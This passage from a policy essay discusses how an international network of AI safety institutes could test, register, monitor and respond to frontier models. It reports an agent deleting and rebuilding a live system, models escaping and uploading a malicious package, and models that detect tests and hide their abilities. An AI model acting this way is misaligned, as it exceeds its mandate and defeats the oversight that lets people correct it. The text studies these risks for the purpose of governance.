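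A reasonable compromise is to have two laboratories, in different countries, for each of the most dangerous abilities and one for everything else. Covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control would then take six assignments among the Network's ten members. Bilateral agreements could supply some of the pairs. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announces that the two countries will share information on frontier risks, but it commits them only to exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

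Specialisation works only if members accept each other's results. *Safer together* points out that this mutual recognition would also spare developers repeated tests and paperwork. However, one laboratory's mistake would affect every member at once. A developer that could choose its laboratory might also choose a lenient one, so the network should assign the laboratories itself.

Members could also recognise a measurement without accepting the conclusion another government draws from it. One country might tolerate a model that solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, while another with badly protected hospital computers might not.

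Komaitis also wants laboratories to be accredited, so that each has to demonstrate its skill and security before it handles frontier models. Accreditation could include blind tests, like the proficiency tests for medical laboratories. The network could take an open-weight model, train a hidden ability into one copy, and send that copy and the original to each laboratory under neutral names. A competent laboratory would find the ability in the altered copy and report nothing unusual in the original.

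Blind tests need more samples than a network could easily prepare. If a laboratory found the hidden ability in 18 of 20 altered models, its measured detection rate would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 99%. Staff might also guess that a model from an unknown developer was a test and take more care than usual.

### Access by contract, law or treaty

Contracts are the quickest way to obtain models. A contract could specify the exact version, how many days before release the laboratory receives it, whether the safeguards are off, and which later changes the developer must disclose. But a contract can't override an order from the developer's government.

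A law can give a regulator the right to demand access to a model, as in the EU, but mainly for models on that regulator's market. Only a treaty could oblige other governments not to block testing, and the US government, which blocked testing in 2026, is among the least likely to sign one. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Trump has rejected calls from technology executives for a coordinated global approach to regulation.

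Adan and colleagues advise against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models. Some members protect their computers less well than others, and technical details could help others copy a dangerous model. Companies may also prefer to choose their partners, particularly since the EU can regulate them and most other members cannot. The Network also cannot make a company comply.

These objections are strong against sending a model to ten laboratories, but weaker against sharing tests. An institute that already has the model could run other members' tests and return the scores. Kenya's testers could check a model in Swahili this way without the model leaving Britain. The developer would still have to agree, and Adan and colleagues warn that companies may offer less access if they know the results will be shared.

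In the Government of the Netherlands' text of the Paris Declaration, developers promise to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This does not require a company that gives one institute access to give it to the others.

### A register of model versions

Laboratories also need to know which models exist. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers of frontier models. Developers would register each model before public deployment, giving details including its size, the computing power used in training, the origin of the training data, the security measures and any test results. They would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Business users would have to check that a model was registered, and governments could fine developers a percentage of their turnover for breaking the rules.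 A model would not have to meet any safety standard to be registered.

A register for surveillance should give every version of a model its own identifier and date, and record whether the weights, safeguards or standard harness have changed. A laboratory needs this to know whether the version it tested in March is still the one on sale in June. McKernon and colleagues describe a useful precedent, an American database of medical devices that records each product's identifier, model and version so that officials can track it throughout its life. Developers could reduce paperwork by grouping models into families and keeping full details only for the most capable model in each important respect. This would suit a regulator that wanted an overview, but a laboratory would still need a record of each version.

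Anyone can check an open-weight model against such a register by computing a digital fingerprint of the published file. Outsiders without access to a hosted model's weights have to trust the developer's label.

Some of the models that escaped in 2026 had not been released, so a duty to register models before public deployment would have taken effect too late. The duty could instead begin when a developer first gives a model tools that might reach outside its test environment. Developers would object that registering this early reveals unreleased products. McKernon and colleagues recommend keeping the register confidential and secure, which partly answers the objection, but a confidential list of every advanced model would be an obvious target for spies.

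*International AI Institutions* describes a broader plan by Mulgan and others for a Global AI Observatory, which would keep a register of crucial AI systems and a standard database of incidents. Linking the two would let analysts see whether incidents cluster around particular versions of a system. If developers also recorded the number of test runs for each version, analysts could calculate incidents per run. However, the Observatory's main report would be annual, which is too slow for frontier models.

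### What to publish

The Paris signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could include test protocols, risk assessments and stress test results. The Declaration does not define "sensitive" or name anyone to decide what qualifies, so a government or company could withhold almost any finding.

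By default, every result could become public after 90 days unless a member gave a specific reason for delay. Security researchers commonly give software makers about that long to fix a flaw before disclosing it. The public record would contain the model version, the ability tested, the score and its uncertainty. The prompts that produced dangerous answers would stay with the laboratories. Adan and colleagues note that institutes may also want to withhold details of a model's architecture and techniques for bringing out its abilities.

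Too much secrecy is also a problem, because a government cannot judge a warning that comes without evidence. After one or two false alarms, it may stop paying attention.

### How often to meet

Suppose ability doubles every *d* months, a committee meets every *T* months, and its evidence is *L* months old on the day it meets. By then, ability has already grown by a factor of 2^(L/d). By the next meeting it will have grown by

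2^((T + L)/d)

since the laboratories collected the evidence, and the old decision will have stood the whole time.

UK AISI's estimates of *d* in 2026 were 4.2 months for software tasks, based on METR's data, and 4.7 months for hacking tasks. Its earlier estimate for hacking was 8 months. Four months is therefore a fair round figure for recent progress, and eight shows what a slowdown would change:

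| Meetings | Age of evidence | Growth before the next decision, *d* = 4 | Growth before the next decision, *d* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 4 months | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| Half-yearly | 2 months | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| Quarterly | 1 month | 2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Monthly | 2 weeks | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |

By the same formula, the committee must meet at least every d × log₂(G) − L months to keep growth within a factor *G*. If ability doubles every four months (*d* = 4), the evidence is one month old (*L* = 1) and the committee will tolerate one doubling (*G* = 2), it must meet every 4 × 1 − 1 = 3 months. If the evidence takes four months to prepare, the interval falls to zero, because ability has already doubled by the time the committee sees the evidence, however often it meets.

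Quarterly meetings seem a sensible start. Monthly meetings would provide more current information, but laboratories would spend much of their time preparing for them, and close comparisons between models need more test runs than most institutes can complete in a few weeks.

These growth figures describe the length of tasks a model can complete, and a model that handles tasks twice as long is not twice as dangerous. The measurements come from software and hacking problems, so they reveal little about biological knowledge, persuasion or the strength of a model's safeguards, and they don't show how a model tends to behave. A smooth curve also hides jumps, such as the one UK AISI saw with Claude Mythos Preview.

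Epoch AI found that the leading model changed about every seven weeks. At that rate, the lead changes about seven times between yearly meetings and about twice between quarterly ones. Even a committee that met quarterly would regularly find that a model it had never discussed had taken the lead, so some tests have to start when a model appears.

### False alarms and second tests

More testing means more false alarms. Suppose a hypothetical network tests 40 versions a year, two of which exceed a capability threshold. Its test flags 90% of the versions above the threshold and 5% of those below it. In an average year, it raises 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 true alarms and 38 × 0.05 = 1.9 false ones. Slightly more than half of the alarms are false because far more versions are below the threshold than above it.

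A second laboratory with the same error rates can help, depending on how the network uses it:

| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Dangerous versions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory decides | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| A second laboratory must confirm | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Both test everything, and either can raise the alarm | 2.0 | 3.7 | Almost none |

Confirmation removes nearly all the false alarms and requires fewer than four extra tests a year, but it also makes the network miss about twice as many dangerous versions.

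This assumes the two laboratories make their mistakes independently. Suppose four of the five percentage points of false positives come from a flaw in a shared test, such as a puzzle whose solution a model can find online. The second laboratory would then repeat most of the first one's errors, and about 1.5 false alarms a year would remain. The second laboratory should therefore use different tasks and a different harness, preferably built by different people.

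Confirmation can't catch a dangerous version that the first laboratory cleared, because nobody sends that version to the second laboratory. The network could have the second laboratory retest a random sample of cleared versions. Even this would fail if the model recognised both tests and hid its ability each time.

Since a second test sometimes rejects a true alarm, minor precautions should not wait for it. After the first alarm, the developer could restrict access for two weeks while the second laboratory ran its test. A withdrawal or public warning could wait for the result. With *d* at four months, the two weeks would add only about 9% to the growth in ability.

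### Mehta's two layers

Mehta takes his measures of risk from financial supervision, but his proposal also includes a reporting system. It covers models that developers use internally for research, testing and production, where rules are weakest. Company testers, hired specialists, independent researchers and government institutes would send reports to a coordinator on four subjects:

- abilities that could help with cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or persuasion;
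- signs of lost control, such as a model copying itself elsewhere or avoiding oversight;
- security breaches, including theft of a model;
- failures of alignment, such as hidden backdoors.

The coordinator would rank each report by how far the harm could spread, whether it was confirmed, and whether similar reports had come from other laboratories. It would then pass the report to a working group with a prepared plan, which might involve cutting network connections, revoking access or warning affected organisations. The most serious cases would go to the US National Security Council. Developers' staff could serve in a working group but could not work on their own company's case.

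In the second layer, riskier models would require stronger precautions. These would depend on the compute-at-risk measure, the hours that outsiders and staff have spent trying to break the model, and a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. A high-risk or inconsistent model would face tighter isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment and more independent audits. The basic level of precaution would follow trends over weeks or a few quarters, but crossing a fixed threshold would tighten controls immediately.

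Mehta proposes that the coordinator treat a jailbreak that works at two or more laboratories within a reporting period as a warning. It could treat escapes the same way. But the coordinator can only combine reports that someone has filed, and Anthropic did not notice its earliest break-in, from April 2026, until July.

Mehta warns that developers could improve their scores without reducing the risk, as banks did with favourable assumptions in their own risk models. International bank rules now limit this with a floor of 72.5% of the standard calculation, and he suggests a similar floor for AI. He also warns that a government could use the reports to coerce companies or demand backdoors. He would exclude model weights from the reports, limit by law how the reports could be used, and make the system expire unless legislators renewed it.

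Mehta proposes the US export-control bureau and CAISI as hosts, but neither has the authority to require such reports. Other countries would appoint their own coordinators and use the same form. Nobody has tried the system, and Mehta acknowledges that estimates built on other estimates could create false confidence. The consistency score would also be unreliable for a model that detects when it is being tested.

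### Signals from outside the companies

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, ask what a monitor could find without relying on reports from developers. They apply open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, to AI systems that operate outside human control. From existing research and 14 expert interviews they identify 12 kinds of trace and give priority to three methods:

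- *Transcripts.* Users post conversations in which a model deceives them or ignores instructions. An observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has already documented hundreds of such incidents.
- *Infrastructure.* Internet address records, security certificates and network traffic may show an agent making unexpected connections or copying itself to other machines.
- *Outputs.* Analysts compare what a system tells its operators with what it actually does.

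Bollinger and colleagues expect trouble first from agents that organisations have deployed legitimately. In December 2025, for example, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The experts they interviewed regarded doing far more than a task requires as one of the most useful warning signs.

They claim that none of the three methods depends on cooperation from frontier developers. That is plausible for transcripts, but for infrastructure, they rate detecting unexpected connections and copying as low in feasibility unless a regulator provides access. Cloud companies, not the public, see most of the relevant traffic, and an agent that runs entirely on someone's own computer leaves even less to find. Users choose which transcripts to post and can fake them, so transcripts can reveal a problem but not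 how common it is.

The paper appeared on 23 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and describes its methods as untested on any confirmed loss of control. The summer's incidents provide a rough test of those methods. Hugging Face found the intruders through its own servers, and no public trace of the Medicare access is known. Outside monitors might have done better at detecting the malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI, because Bollinger and colleagues include activity in public code libraries among their 12 traces and rate it as highly feasible to monitor. Open sources would add a useful event-based channel to a network, but the network would still need compulsory reports.

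Bollinger and colleagues want an international monitoring body that belongs to no single country, with national AI institutes as its link to confidential data.

### Who pays

They identify steady funding from outside the AI industry as the most valuable structural change, and think philanthropists could pay for a start now. But a philanthropist can lose interest, and a duty desk cannot close for a year while its staff look for another funder.

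Adan and colleagues suggest funding the network through voluntary government contributions at first, and later through a formula based on factors such as GDP. If the formula used GDP alone, the United States would pay roughly half of the total among present members, so its withdrawal could ruin the budget. Capping each country's share would reduce that risk but increase what the other members pay.

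Developers could also help fund the network, as vaccine makers do for the influenza system. A compulsory levy would give a company less influence than a donation, because the company could not stop paying after an unwelcome result. The network would still need enough public money to keep operating through a dispute with the industry.

### Who acts on a result

Scheduled reviews and urgent tests can use the same laboratories. Here is one possible arrangement, with illustrative deadlines:

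| What starts the work | What the laboratories do | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly meeting | Run the same core tests on all leading versions | Member governments publish a decision or their reasons for making none |
| A new version with materially greater abilities | Run the core tests before release | The developer strengthens safeguards or delays; a regulator intervenes if it has the power |
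| One laboratory's alarm | Run different tests at a second laboratory within two weeks | The developer restricts access in the meantime |
| An escape or break-in | Check within three days whether others have the same weakness | The central office warns those at risk; developers search their records |
| A dangerous open-weight model | Test the published weights immediately | Computer security agencies help organisations protect themselves |

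The duty to publish reasons is adapted from Mehta. The coordinator he proposes would have to respond publicly to a common measure of how fast AI is advancing, but could still use its judgement. A committee with a similar duty could not simply ignore an inconvenient result.

An alert about hacking is useful only to a country that can act on it. NDTV Profit reports that two British government pilot projects used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and that officials are working to repair such flaws faster. A country without people to do such repairs could do little with the same warning. Stanciuc reports that the September call for control asks governments to give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation, but a region will also need technicians to make repairs.

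Developers can act fastest. The companies that signed the Paris Declaration committed to having ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The text does not oblige them to shut down a model because a foreign laboratory has raised an alarm. An access contract could require the developer to pause a version after a confirmed alarm, and require the network to justify or withdraw the alarm within a fixed number of days.
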